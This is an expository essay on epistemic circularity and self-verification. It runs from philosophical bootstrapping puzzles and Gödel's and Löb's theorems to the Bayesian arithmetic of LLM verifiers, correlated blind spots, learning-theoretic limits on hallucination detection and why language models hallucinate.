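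Titelbaum makes a more specific objection to bootstrapping, which is that it allows what he calls no-lose investigations. Before such an investigation begins, a person lacks justification for some claim. She already knows that the investigation will justify her in believing the claim if it is true, and that nothing in the investigation will justify her in denying it.

His example is a king who has heard from an unreliable source that a visiting jester, Giacomo, is a ladies' man. The king orders Giacomo to describe his conquests truthfully if he has had any, and otherwise to make up something convincing. Giacomo talks all evening, and everything he says is true. A reliabilist who counts this as reliable testimony has to say that the king now has good reason to believe the rumour, even though he knew he would hear such stories whether or not the rumour was true.

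Vogel had considered the idea that bootstrapping is defective because it can't give any other result, but he had doubts about it. The process by which I judge that I am conscious could never lead me to judge that I am not, yet it is surely reliable. Titelbaum replies that anyone who can use that process is already justified in believing that he is conscious, so unlike Roxanne, he doesn't start from ignorance. This seems right, and it narrows the objection to cases where a process that can't give a negative result takes someone from not knowing to knowing.

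However, according to Titelbaum, a philosopher who wants to rule out no-lose investigations without becoming a sceptic must give up either closure or externalism. Closure is the principle that we have justification for whatever follows from our justified beliefs. One way to give up externalism is to hold that anyone who lacks justification for a belief is in a position to notice the lack. Titelbaum admits that he hasn't proved that these are the only options.

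Reliabilists can reply that circular arguments are useless only for persuading doubters, or for removing a definite reason to distrust a source. These points are true, but they don't explain what is wrong in Roxanne's case. She doesn't know whether the gauge works, but nobody is arguing with her and she has no particular reason to distrust it.

Becker (2013), in *Why reliabilism does not permit easy knowledge*, argues that the objection depends on too crude an understanding of "reliable". There is room for such a reply. A driver with a broken gauge who followed Roxanne's procedure would also conclude that her gauge was accurate, so the procedure is a poor way to check gauges, even though Roxanne's own gauge is a good way to check fuel. But it is hard to decide which process to assess. What Roxanne does looks reliable if it is described as "reading this particular gauge and drawing the consequences",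 but not if it is described as "certifying gauges by their own readings". Alston had noted that reliabilists face this choice everywhere. Kallestrup (2012), in *Bootstrap and rollback*, rejects recent attempts to accept knowledge gained by bootstrapping, and attributes the problem to a more general kind of epistemic circularity.

In *What's the Matter with Epistemic Circularity?*, Barnett (2013) argues that most of these philosophers misidentify Roxanne's mistake. On his view, she goes wrong at step 2 on the first morning, when she believes the gauge, and makes no special mistake when she considers whether it is reliable.

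Barnett argues for this by assuming the opposite. Suppose Roxanne is justified in believing on the first day that the tank is full. She can see that the gauge reads "full", and these two beliefs together entail that the gauge is right. It would be very odd to hold both and remain undecided about what follows from them. The same goes for the other nine days. Small risks of error add up over many beliefs, but ten beliefs are too few for this to matter much, since a gauge that is right 99.9% of the time has a 99% chance of being right ten times in a row. Once she believes that the gauge was right all ten times, she can hardly stay neutral about whether it works, because a gauge that picked at random from five readings would manage this only about once in ten million tries. So if we accept her belief on the first day, we must also accept her conclusion on the tenth. He avoids that conclusion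 by rejecting the belief on the first day.

She should still take the gauge into account. Barnett's rule is that her confidence in a reading should normally equal the gauge's *expected* reliability, the average of its possible levels of reliability, weighted by how probable she thinks each one is. Suppose she thinks there is a 50% chance that the gauge is perfect and a 50% chance that it picks at random from five readings, and that she has no idea how much fuel there is. When it reads "full", she should be 60% confident that the tank is full. Fifty points come from the chance that the gauge is perfect, and the other ten from the chance that a useless gauge is right by luck. Her confidence that the gauge is perfect stays at 50%, even after a thousand readings.

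If she treats the 60% as certainty, she excludes the cases in which a useless gauge got it wrong. The gauge is perfect in five out of six of the remaining cases, so one look at the needle raises her confidence that it is perfect from 50% to 83%. That increase comes entirely from trusting the reading too much.

For fuel gauges, this seems to be the best diagnosis. It explains why Titelbaum's investigations can't be lost and where the unearned confidence comes from. But applying the same rule to eyesight and memory would lead back to scepticism. Barnett therefore applies it only to outside sources, such as gauges and other people, and thinks that we may trust our own faculties without prior evidence. This would rescue Alston's argument about the goldfinch, but it depends heavily on a difference between faculties and instruments that Reid denied and that Barnett defends mainly in other work.

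### Asking the source directly

Reid's dishonest man differs slightly from Roxanne's gauge because he answers a question about himself. Barnett calls this self-verification. His example is Raymond, who visits an island where knights always answer correctly, knaves always answer incorrectly and fools answer at random. Raymond meets an islander, asks "Are you a knight?", hears "yes" and believes it.

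Unlike Roxanne's procedure, this one could have given a negative answer, since a fool might have said "no". Keith DeRose used this point to defend Descartes against Reid. He argued that if reason could have turned out to undermine itself, then learning that it doesn't has some value.

Barnett agrees that a "yes" can be some evidence of reliability, but only if Raymond can rule out knaves. Suppose Raymond thinks the three types are equally likely. Knights and knaves will certainly say "yes", and a fool will say it half the time. After hearing "yes", Raymond should think there is a 40% chance that the islander is a knight, a 40% chance that he is a knave and a 20% chance that he is a fool. The islander is now less likely to be a fool, but Raymond should still think the next answer has only a 50% chance of being right. This weakens the defence of Descartes, because the demon he worried about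 would make his reasoning systematically wrong, like a knave's answers.

If there are no knaves, a "yes" does count in the islander's favour, but it is weaker evidence than the islander's word on other subjects. Suppose there are 200 islanders, half knights and half fools. When asked whether they are knights, all 100 knights say "yes" and so do 50 of the fools, so 100 of the 150 "yes" answers, or two-thirds, are correct. If we instead ask each islander whether some other islander is a knight, and half of those others are, three-quarters of the "yes" answers will be correct.

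The fools are right half the time on both questions. But a fool who is wrong about himself always calls himself a knight, while his mistakes about other people go in both directions. Barnett regards this as a statistical bias to be allowed for like any other, not as a sign that asking a source about itself is uniquely flawed.

### A system that proves its own consistency

Mathematicians faced a precise version of Reid's problem in the early twentieth century. A formal system is a set of axioms and rules for deriving theorems from them. It is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. David Hilbert hoped to prove that the systems used in mathematics were consistent, using only elementary methods that nobody doubted. Kurt Gödel then found a way to code statements about proofs as statements about whole numbers, so a system capable of arithmetic can express the claim that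 it is consistent.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, from 1931, applies to any formal system that includes a modest amount of arithmetic and whose axioms a computer program could list. If such a system is consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency.

Martin Löb proved a related theorem in 1955. Prov(P) is the statement that T proves P, so "Prov(P) → P" means that T is reliable about P, in the sense that if T proves P, then P is true. Löb showed that T can prove "Prov(P) → P" only if it can also prove P itself.

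The proof uses a sentence that refers to itself:

1. Suppose that T proves Prov(P) → P.
2. Gödel's coding lets us write a sentence L that T can prove equivalent to "Prov(L) → P". Roughly, L means "if T proves this sentence, then P".
3. T proves Prov(L) → Prov(P). This is because if T proves L, it also proves Prov(L), and P follows from those two.
4. Steps 1 and 3 give Prov(L) → P.
5. But that is equivalent to L. So T proves L, and therefore also proves Prov(L).
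6. From steps 4 and 5, T proves P.

Gödel's theorem now follows in a few lines. Let ⊥ be a contradiction, such as 0 = 1.

1. Suppose that T proves its own consistency, which is the statement "not Prov(⊥)".
2. "Not A" is logically equivalent to "A → ⊥". So T proves Prov(⊥) → ⊥.
3. By Löb's theorem, with ⊥ in place of P, T proves ⊥.
4. So T is inconsistent.

A system's proof of its own consistency would reassure nobody. In standard logic, every statement follows from a contradiction, so an inconsistent system proves everything, including its own consistency, just as a liar will tell you that he is honest. Among the systems Gödel's theorem covers, only the inconsistent ones prove their own consistency, so such a proof would show that the system is inconsistent.

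None of this is a reason to doubt arithmetic. Mathematicians have good grounds for thinking that its usual axioms are consistent, the simplest being that they seem to be true of the whole numbers. Gerhard Gentzen proved their consistency in 1936, but his proof used a principle that the axioms themselves can't prove, and someone who doubted the axioms could doubt that principle too. The same limit applies to the systems that proof assistants (programs that check mathematical proofs) rely on.

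### What a self-check can still do

A source of belief can show that it is unreliable even if it cannot show that it is reliable. In 1902 Bertrand Russell wrote to Gottlob Frege, who had built a system for deriving arithmetic from logic, about the class of all classes that are not members of themselves. Frege's axioms imply that this class exists, and that it both is and is not a member of itself. Russell needed only the system itself to show that it was inconsistent, and others could accept his conclusion without trusting the system.

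Deriving a contradiction shows that a system is inconsistent, but proving the sentence "this system is inconsistent" does not, because some consistent systems prove it. One example is ordinary arithmetic with the added axiom that ordinary arithmetic is inconsistent. A system that proves its own inconsistency is still seriously flawed, because either it is inconsistent or it has proved something false.

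The islanders show the same asymmetry. If Raymond asks whether the islander is a knight and hears "no", he can be certain the islander is a fool, since knights and knaves both say "yes". The asymmetry is smaller with less extreme sources. Suppose half of all sources are right 90% of the time and half are right 50%, and we ask one whether it belongs to the better group. After a "yes", the chance that it belongs to the better group rises from 50% to about 64%. After a "no", the chance that it belongs to the worse group rises from 50% to about 83%.

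If Roxanne looked at the gauge twice within a minute, with the car parked, and it read "full" and then "¼", she would know without a dipstick that at least one reading was wrong, though she would still need the dipstick to find out how much fuel she had. She would learn much less from two matching readings. They would be slight evidence against a gauge whose readings are random, but a needle stuck at "full" would pass this test every time.

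## How much does one more check add?

A check gives us evidence about an answer. The strength of that evidence depends on how often the check passes correct answers and how often it passes wrong ones. To work out what a second check would add, we need one more fact besides these two rates.

### One check

Suppose a generator gets 70% of questions right, and a verifier accepts 90% of the correct answers and 40% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, the verifier accepts 63 of the 70 correct ones and 12 of the 30 wrong ones. So 63 of the 75 answers it accepts are correct, a precision of 84%.

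This is an instance of Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence. If *p* is the generator's accuracy, *t* the true acceptance rate and *f* the false acceptance rate, then

precision = *pt* / (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

*Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) states the rule in terms of odds, which is simpler. Before the check, the odds that an answer is correct are 70 to 30, or about 2.33 to 1. An acceptance multiplies them by *t*/*f*, here 0.9/0.4 = 2.25, to give 5.25 to 1, which is 84% again.

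For a given generator, precision depends only on the ratio of the two acceptance rates. A stricter verifier that accepted 45% of the correct answers and 20% of the wrong ones would also have a precision of 84%, but it would reject more than half of the correct answers. A verifier that accepts everything, or decides by tossing a coin, has a ratio of 1, so its approval doesn't change the odds that an answer is correct.

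The verifier gain (precision minus accuracy) is 14 percentage points here. As a formula,

verifier gain = *p*(1 − *p*)(*t* − *f*) / (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

The gain therefore depends on the generator as well as the verifier. If the generator were 95% accurate, the same acceptance rates would give a precision of about 98%, a gain of less than 3 points, because there would be few errors to remove.

### What happens to the rejected answers

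Although 84% of the answers the verifier accepts are correct, a user whose generator has only one attempt gets a correct answer to 63% of the questions, down from 70% without the verifier. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) found this effect in a system that repairs software, where filtering single attempts through a language-model verifier cut the share of problems solved from 32.5% to 25.1%.

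If the generator can retry until the verifier accepts an answer, the figure rises to 79% with two attempts and 83% with three, and approaches 84% with more. Lu and colleagues tested 144 pairings of solver and verifier and found that verifier gain predicted the actual improvement, and did so better with ten attempts than with three.

But these figures assume that all questions are equally hard. Suppose instead that the generator always gets the same 70% of questions right and the other 30% wrong. If it retries until the verifier accepts, the verifier will eventually accept a wrong answer to every hard question, so accuracy will be 70%, the same as without the verifier. Real generators fall in between. One small model in Iyengar's data solved the average competition problem 27% of the time, but it almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems. A user who can leave rejected questions blank still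 gets the 84%.

### Two checks, three checks and more

Suppose an answer must pass several checks. For simplicity, assume every check accepts the same 63 correct answers, so adding a check changes only the number of wrong answers that pass them all.

If the checks make independent errors, each one passes 40% of the wrong answers that reach it. The 12 wrong answers left after the first check fall to 4.8 after the second and 1.9 after the third, and precision rises from 84% to 93% to 97%.

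The checks might instead share a blind spot containing a quarter of the wrong answers, which they always pass, while each check passes any other wrong answer with probability 20%. Of the 30 wrong answers, 7.5 are in the blind spot. The first check passes those and 4.5 others, for a total of 12, the same as in the independent case. The second check leaves 8.4 wrong answers and the third leaves 7.7. Precision is 84% after one check, 88% after two and 89% after three. More checks cannot remove the 7.5 wrong answers in the blind spot, so precision never exceeds 63/70.5, or about 89%.

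If the second check merely repeats the first, as when someone runs the same program twice on the same input, precision stays at 84%.

| Checks passed | Independent errors | A quarter of wrong answers in a blind spot | Each check repeats the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 84% | 84% |
| 2 | 93% | 88% | 84% |
| 3 | 97% | 89% | 84% |
| Endless | approaches 100% | approaches about 89% | 84% |

*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) explains why later checks catch a smaller share of the wrong answers they receive. The second check sees only the wrong answers that the first one accepted. In the example, errors in the verifier's blind spot make up 25% of the original wrong answers but over 60% of those that survive one check. The false acceptance rate therefore rises from 40% at the first check to 70% at the second and 91% at the third, even though the verifier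 hasn't changed.

Repeated checks can also help less than independent ones would when every error can be caught but some are harder to catch than others. Han calculates an example in which half of the answers are correct and each check catches 70% of the errors on average. After five checks, 4.7% of the surviving answers are wrong, compared with the 0.2% expected if the checks were independent. Precision still approaches 100% as checks are added, but much more slowly.

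Han's numbers come from a model of checking, but real verifiers can behave in much the same way. In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) had a language model judge each of a set of mathematical proofs up to 64 times. They counted the votes and chose a cutoff that rejected at most 5% of the valid proofs. They could reject 41% of the invalid proofs with 16 votes and 40% with 64. Extra checks do sometimes help. Iyengar found that taking the majority of nine verdicts instead of a single verdict made almost no difference on a set of competition mathematics problems, but added 1 to 5 points on graduate-level science questions.

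The regress argument's objection is that nobody can finish an endless series of checks, but in the blind-spot example nobody needs to. All the checks after the third would together add about a quarter of a percentage point. Shared errors determine the limit that the series approaches. A different kind of check that caught even half of the blind spot would raise that limit to about 94%, which repeating the old check could never do.

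The example favors repeated checking in one respect, because a correct answer that passes once never fails later. If each check instead rejected 10% of the remaining correct answers, with the same blind spot, precision would peak at about 87% and then fall, because the checks would keep removing correct answers while the 7.5 wrong ones stayed. After fourteen checks it would be 68%, which is worse than with no checking.

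### A stronger claim about shared errors

*Limits of Self-Correction in LLMs* (Brilliant, 2026) gives a more general theorem. Let Z be a hidden variable that describes the blind spots a generator and verifier share. If, given the answer and Z, the verdicts carry no further information about whether the answer is correct, then any number of verdicts together carry no more information about correctness than Z does.

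The proof is valid, but its conclusion depends almost entirely on an assumption that is much stronger than it looks. In the worked example, let Z record whether an answer is in the blind spot. Outside the blind spot, the verifier still accepts 90% of correct answers and only 20% of wrong ones, so its verdicts remain informative and the assumption is false. We could make the assumption true by letting Z also record whether the answer is correct, but then the theorem would be uninformative. Brilliant concedes that the bound is empty unless somebody specifies Z in advance, and that even then it might be too high to matter.

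A second check can still be useful when there is a ceiling on the precision that many checks can reach. In the example, it raises precision by four points. The February version of *Limits of Self-Correction in LLMs* also asserted that showing the answer to the same model in a fresh context reduces the correlation between errors. By April, Brilliant was calling this an as yet unvalidated engineering heuristic. The preprint contains no measurements, and its most useful advice is to measure the two acceptance rates.

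### Learning the error rates

So far the example has assumed that the verifier accepts 40% of wrong answers. Someone with a real verifier has to measure that rate, and he can't do it from the verdicts alone, just as Roxanne couldn't test her gauge by reading it. Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, repeatedly retrained a small model on corrections to the answers that a verifier had rejected. Throughout the retraining, about 3% of the answers the system delivered were wrong according to the verifier, but between 14% and 32% were wrong according to the known solutions. This was a single training run, but the gap is far too large to blame on that.

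The verifier now needs checking too, which can be done by testing it on answers that somebody already knows to be right or wrong. This seems to bring back the regress, but the verifier doesn't need a second verifier to go over all its verdicts.

Suppose we give the verifier 300 wrong answers, chosen independently, and it rejects every one. If its false acceptance rate were 1%, the chance of this would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. A higher rate would make it less likely still. We can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. (This means that a verifier with a rate of 1% or more would get through such a test less than one time in twenty. It doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that this particular verifier is that good.)

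If something never happens in *n* cases, the upper limit on its rate is about 3/*n*. Doctors use this shortcut, called the rule of three, which *Missing data as data* credits to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. Tighter limits require many more trials. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, puts the number needed for a 0.1% limit at 2,995 trials without a failure.

The labelled sample can replace a further verifier because it puts an upper bound on the error rate for all the new answers at once, though it doesn't show which of them are wrong. A second verifier would have to judge each new answer, and we would need to know its error rate too. An error that the first verifier always misses is as likely to appear in the sample as any other equally common error, and the label exposes it when it does.

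This only works if the labels are right. Whoever supplies them is like Chisholm's particularist, who starts from cases he believes he knows, and can be wrong about them. Nie and colleagues re-examined proofs that PhD-level mathematicians had annotated and found that 5 of the 42 marked valid were invalid.

Error rates estimated from small samples are very uncertain. If the 40% in the worked example came from 12 acceptances among 30 wrong answers, the 95% interval for the false acceptance rate would run from about 25% to 58%. Precision could then be anywhere from 78% to 90%, even if we knew the other two rates exactly.

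Labelled cases can also show whether a second check is worth having. The test is to run the verifier twice on each known wrong answer. In the example, 16% of wrong answers will pass both times if the errors are independent, 28% if there is a blind spot, and 40% if the second run repeats the first. Han points out that two verdicts per answer are enough to estimate the correlation, but that the ceiling is much harder to estimate. Until someone has run the check dozens of times, an error that passes 97% of the time looks almost the same as one that always passes.

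Once we know both acceptance rates, we can estimate a generator's accuracy on new questions without labelling any more answers. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) does this with a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. The formula subtracts the false acceptance rate from the share of answers accepted, then divides the result by the difference between the two acceptance rates. In the example, this is (0.75 − 0.40)/(0.90 − 0.40), or 70%, the accuracy we started with. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the estimate becomes unstable when the two rates are close, because the divisor is close to zero.

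### Will the next case be like the sample?

All of this assumes that future answers resemble the labelled ones. The labelled cases must also be independent, since 300 versions of one mistake are little more than one test. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) points out that collecting more labels narrows the interval but doesn't make future answers any more like the labelled ones.

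The assumption that measured error rates carry over to new cases is easy to break. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a language model to decide whether points from different reviews of a scientific paper were similar. The researchers estimated the model's error rates from 164 labelled pairs of points and applied them to 65,704 pairs. Some of those pairs compared two human reviewers, but none of the labelled pairs did. The researchers call the assumption plausible but untested.

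Changing the generator is especially risky. Rajput and colleagues kept the verifier fixed and gave it answers to school mathematics problems from models of increasing size. The verifier's false acceptance rate rose from 12% on answers from the smallest model to 55% on answers from one 28 times as large, probably because better models make subtler mistakes. The error rate therefore depends on both the generator and the verifier, and must be measured again when either changes.

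Nie and colleagues have a more careful method for setting a verifier's cutoff, but it limits only false rejections, not false acceptances. They ran their verifier on 100 proofs known to be valid and chose a cutoff that should, with 90% confidence, reject no more than 5% of future valid proofs. On new problems, the verifier rejected 2 of 50 valid proofs and accepted 13 of 58 invalid ones (22%).

This makes sense for their purpose because a human expert reads everything that passes, so a false acceptance only wastes the expert's time, while a false rejection might lose a discovery. Still, the expert can waste a lot of time when correct answers are rare. If one proof in 100 is valid, the expert would read 45 proofs for each valid one with the verifier from the worked example, instead of 100 without it. If no expert reads the accepted answers, false acceptances are the errors that need limiting,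 and the same method would limit them if the 100 labelled proofs were invalid.

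## Can a learner detect its own errors in principle?

Measuring a verifier's error rate requires answers that somebody has already marked right or wrong. A language model gets most of its training text in pretraining, the first stage, where it learns to predict a huge body of writing in which nobody has labelled the false sentences. If that writing contained only true sentences, could a learner work out from it which other sentences are false? Learning theorists have studied an idealised version of this question since the 1960s, and for most interesting cases the answer is no.

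### Gold's game

E. Mark Gold published the basic model in 1967. A learner and an adversary both know a collection of sets, which Gold called languages. The adversary secretly picks one set, K, and lists its members one at a time, in any order and with any repetitions, as long as every member eventually appears. After each member, the learner guesses which set the adversary picked. The learner wins if, from some point on, every guess is K. A collection is "identifiable in the limit" if some learner wins whichever set and order the adversary chooses. Here we can think of K as the set of true statements, and of each set in the collection as one way the world might be.

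Suppose the sets are {1}, {1, 2}, {1, 2, 3} and so on. The learner can win by always naming the set that stops at the largest number it has heard. If K is {1, ..., 7}, the adversary must eventually read out 7, and from then on the learner is right.

But the learner never finds out that it has won. The adversary could repeat the numbers from 1 to 7 for a million turns and then read out 8, so whenever the learner announced that it had finished, it might be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* (2002) gives the example of an ornithologist who assumes that all ravens are black until she sees one that isn't. She will settle on the right answer whatever colour ravens are, but if they are all black she will never be certain of it, because, in William James's phrase, "no bell tolls". A more cautious colleague who refuses to generalise does worse, because he never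 reaches an answer if all ravens are black. An externalist could say that the ornithologist ends up knowing the answer without knowing that she knows it.

Now add one more set to the collection, the set of all natural numbers. No learner can win this version. The adversary reads out 1 over and over until the learner names {1}, then 2 until it names {1, 2}, then 3, and so on. If the learner ever fails to follow, the adversary stays where he is, and the learner never settles on the set he is listing. If it always follows, the adversary ends up reading out every natural number, while the learner changes its mind for ever. (The adversary has to pick K in advance, but the learner is a fixed rule, so he can work out beforehand how it will respond.)

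In 1980 Dana Angluin worked out exactly which collections are identifiable. Each set in the collection needs a "tell-tale", a finite group of its members that is not wholly contained in any smaller set in the collection that lies inside it. Once the learner has heard the tell-tale, it can name the set without risking one that is too big. The number 7 is a tell-tale for {1, ..., 7}, because every set in the collection that contains 7 also contains 1 to 6. The set of all natural numbers has no tell-tale, because any finite group of numbers has a largest member, say 57, and {1, ..., 57} contains the whole group. A learner also needs a way to find the tell-tales, as *Differentially Private Language Generation and Identification in the Limit* (2026) points out.

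How hard it is to learn the set of all natural numbers depends on which other sets the learner must distinguish it from. If the candidates are the multiples of 1 (all the natural numbers), the multiples of 2, the multiples of 3 and so on, a learner can identify any of them by taking the greatest common divisor of the numbers it has heard. After 12 and 18 it names the multiples of 6, and if 20 comes next it switches to the multiples of 2. The divisor can shrink only a finite number of times, so the learner eventually stops changing its answer.

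Johnson (2004), in *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science*, complains that psychologists and linguists have often missed this. Some blamed the complexity of grammar, but a learner that always answers "English" will learn English, however complex it is. Others thought children escape the theorem because they have helpful biases or limited memories. The proof covers every possible learner, so a bias helps only if it rules out enough candidate languages.

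### From naming the truth to spotting errors

Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) proved in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* that, in Gold's setting, a verifier's task of detecting falsehoods is no easier than identifying the whole truth, even though it sounds easier.

They add a set G, which represents everything a language model might output. The adversary lists K as before. After each example, the detector may ask whether G contains particular statements, but only finitely many. It then answers "error" if it judges that G includes something outside K, and "no error" otherwise. It succeeds if its answers are right from some point on. They prove that a detector that always succeeds exists if and only if the collection is identifiable in the limit.

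A detector can use an identifier by treating its current guess as the truth and searching through more and more statements for one that is in G but not in the guess. For example, suppose the collection contains {1}, {1, 2}, {1, 2, 3} and so on, but not the set of all natural numbers, and G is {1, ..., 10}. The detector answers "error" until it receives a number that is 10 or more, and "no error" from then on. If K is {1, ..., 7}, it never receives such a number and correctly keeps answering "error". If K is {1, ..., 12}, it eventually receives one and correctly switches to "no error".

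A detector can be turned into an identifier by running it on each set in the list of candidates, as if that set were the model's output. A candidate that lacks some member of K drops out when the adversary presents that member. A candidate that contains all of K and something extra never conflicts with the examples, but the detector eventually answers "error" for it. If K is {1, ..., 7}, the examples eliminate {1, ..., 5} and the detector eliminates {1, ..., 9}. Eventually, K is the first candidate on the list that passes both tests, and it remains so from then on.

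So where nobody can identify K, nobody can detect errors either. We can also see this directly. Put the set of all natural numbers back into the collection, and let G be that set. The right answer is "no error" if K is all the natural numbers, and "error" if K stops anywhere. The adversary can defeat any detector as follows:

1. He reads out 1 over and over. This is a complete list of {1}, so the detector must eventually answer "error".
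2. When it does, he moves on to 2, 3, 4 and so on. If he never stopped, he would list every natural number, so the detector must eventually switch to "no error".
3. Suppose it switches when he reaches 57. He now repeats 57, which makes a complete list of {1, ..., 57}, so the detector must eventually switch back to "error".
4. He moves on to 58, and continues in the same way.

If the detector ever fails to switch, the adversary stays where he is and the detector is wrong forever. If it always switches, the adversary ends up listing all the natural numbers, so the right answer was "no error", which the detector has abandoned infinitely many times.

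Labels change the result. Suppose the adversary must list every natural number and say whether it belongs to K. The detector answers "no error" until a member of G is labelled "false", then answers "error" from that point on. If K is {1, ..., 7}, the number 8 eventually arrives with the label "false". If K is all the natural numbers, no number is labelled "false", so the detector is right from the start. Karbasi and colleagues proved that the same strategy works for every countable collection, meaning one whose members can be put in a numbered list.

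When the detector answers "error", it can prove this by identifying a false statement in G, and nothing that comes later can change that. It can never prove a "no error" answer, even if it has been right since the first turn, because after a thousand numbers labelled true, the next may still be false.

### What the theorem leaves open

Karbasi and colleagues think their results explain why language models are poor at spotting hallucinations (fluent but false outputs) and why training on human feedback has been indispensable. The theorem gives only modest support to either claim.

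The result treats a single false statement among infinitely many as a failure. A user who accepts an error rate below 1% can get reasonable assurance from 300 labelled answers. The researchers leave open whether detection becomes easier when the detector only has to determine whether errors exceed some threshold.

The theorem also covers a detector that must judge any set G, while a learner that checks itself has some control over what it outputs. Suppose K is either all the integers or all the integers from some negative number upwards. A learner that outputs only new positive numbers will never make a mistake. Yet no detector can work out from true examples whether the set of all integers goes beyond K, because the adversary can use the same trick as before. Answering is therefore easier than checking in this case. In 2024 Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan proved much more generally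 that, for any countable collection of infinite sets, some learner can eventually produce only new members of K, whichever of those sets K is. If that learner approved all its own outputs, its verdicts would be right from then on too, but like Alice with her 95 correct answers, it would be unable to tell right from wrong.

A third gap concerns single statements. A detector that labels each statement false until it appears among the true examples will eventually label each one correctly. Such a detector is useless in practice because it rejects every true statement that hasn't yet appeared, but it shows that the theorem's difficulty lies in judging an infinite set all at once.

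Real training text doesn't fit the assumption that every example is true. It contains many unlabelled falsehoods, as well as book reviews, corrections and arguments in which people say that something is false. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), however, came close to the ideal case in *The Future of Facts*. They trained small models on invented facts, such as the cure for a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari, and then on versions with a different answer. The models gave the new answer when asked the question, but when asked to check statements, they could accept both the old answer and the new one. Nothing in the training data had marked the old answer as false.

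As for human feedback, the theorem shows that labels are sufficient but not that they are necessary. The open questions Karbasi and colleagues list include other kinds of feedback, noisy labels, and the number of labels a detector needs.

*On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for how many labelled examples a learner needs to find a reliable verifier of step-by-step solutions. Suppose one of N candidate verifiers is perfect. The learner tests them all on labelled solutions, with the first faulty step marked in each wrong one, and keeps any candidate that makes no mistakes. To be 95% confident that the chosen verifier's error rate is at most 1%, the learner needs about (ln N + 3)/0.01 solutions. This is 300 for one candidate, the same as the rule of three, and only about 1,680 for a million.

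If the learner sees only randomly chosen correct solutions and must produce a verifier that never accepts a faulty one, the number of examples needed can grow in proportion to N instead of its logarithm. A million candidates might then require about a million solutions. The comparison isn't quite fair, because never accepting a faulty solution is a stricter goal. But when the learner gets a short, complete list of the approved solutions to each problem, the number again grows only with the logarithm of N, even for a verifier that accepts no faulty solutions on most problems. The verifier can then reject anything that isn't on the list, so the list can largely replace labelled wrong solutions.

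Balcan and colleagues also warn that the simpler guarantee behind the figure of 1,680 no longer holds when a generator keeps revising its solution until the verifier accepts it, because the revised solutions may not resemble the ones in the sample.

### Errors a model can't help making

Gold's theorem concerns what happens in the limit and gives no error rates. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) connects the rate at which a model generates errors with the rate at which it would misjudge statements. The result applies to base models, which have only been pretrained, and assumes that the training text contains no errors.

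They divide plausible statements into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors. They then imagine a test in which half the statements come from the training text, and are therefore valid, while the other half are errors chosen at random from E. The model acts as the judge. It accepts a statement if it gives that statement a probability greater than 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors in E. The result is

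generation error rate ≥ 2 × misjudgement rate − |V|/|E| − δ

The last term, δ, measures calibration. It is the difference between the share of the model's own output that clears the threshold and the share of the training text that does.

The proof is short:

1. Twice the misjudgement rate is the share of random errors that the judge accepts plus the share of valid text that it rejects.
2. Each error it accepts has a probability above 1/|E|. So the share of errors it accepts is no more than the probability that the model generates one of them.
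3. The share of valid text it rejects is, to within δ, the share of the model's output that falls below the threshold. That output consists of the remaining errors and some valid statements. Each of those valid statements has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so together they account for at most |V|/|E|.
4. Adding these up, twice the misjudgement rate is at most the generation error rate plus |V|/|E| plus δ.

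If a person's birthday never appears in the training text, there is one valid date and, ignoring leap years, 364 errors. A model with no information gives each date a probability of 1/365, which is just below the threshold of 1/364, so it rejects them all. It misjudges the valid half of the test and is right about the other half, so its misjudgement rate is 50%. No date exceeds the threshold, so δ is zero. The inequality then gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or about 99.7%, which is almost exactly how often a random guess would be wrong.

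Facts that the training data mentions only once are almost as hard for a base model to get right. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

A model could avoid all these errors by answering "I don't know" to everything, but then δ would be large, because the training text doesn't answer everything that way. Pretraining tends to keep δ small. If the model gave the statements above the threshold too much or too little probability, rescaling those probabilities would improve its predictions, and pretraining optimizes for better predictions. Kalai and colleagues therefore conclude that hallucinations are inevitable for base models but not for language models in general.

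The inequality predicts errors where the model can't separate valid statements from invalid ones, so self-verification that draws on the same training won't find the right birthday. The model may still be able to tell that it is guessing, and abstain. If the model in the example rejected every date it came up with, it would be right 364 times out of 365, and wrong only when it rejected the correct date.

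Kalai and colleagues argue that models still guess partly because benchmarks reward guessing. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". They propose stating a penalty in the instructions. For instance, the instructions could tell the model to answer only if it is more than 90% confident, because a mistake loses nine points and a correct answer earns one.

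### Why checking is often easier

All of this is hard to reconcile with the common view that checking an answer is easier than finding one. That view has good support in computer science. Suppose we want to know whether some of fifty given numbers add up to a particular total. There are more than a million billion selections to try, but checking any one of them takes at most 49 additions.

Problems like this belong to the class NP. A yes-or-no problem is in NP if every "yes" has a reasonably short certificate that a program can check quickly. Here the certificate is the friend's selection, and "quickly" means in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's length. The class P contains the problems that a program can solve quickly without a certificate. Most computer scientists believe that some problems in NP are not in P, but nobody has proved it, so Davidson and colleagues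 overstate the result when they call finding a solution "provably harder" than checking one. NP requires short certificates only for "yes" answers, so if no selection adds up to the total, there may be no short way to prove that.

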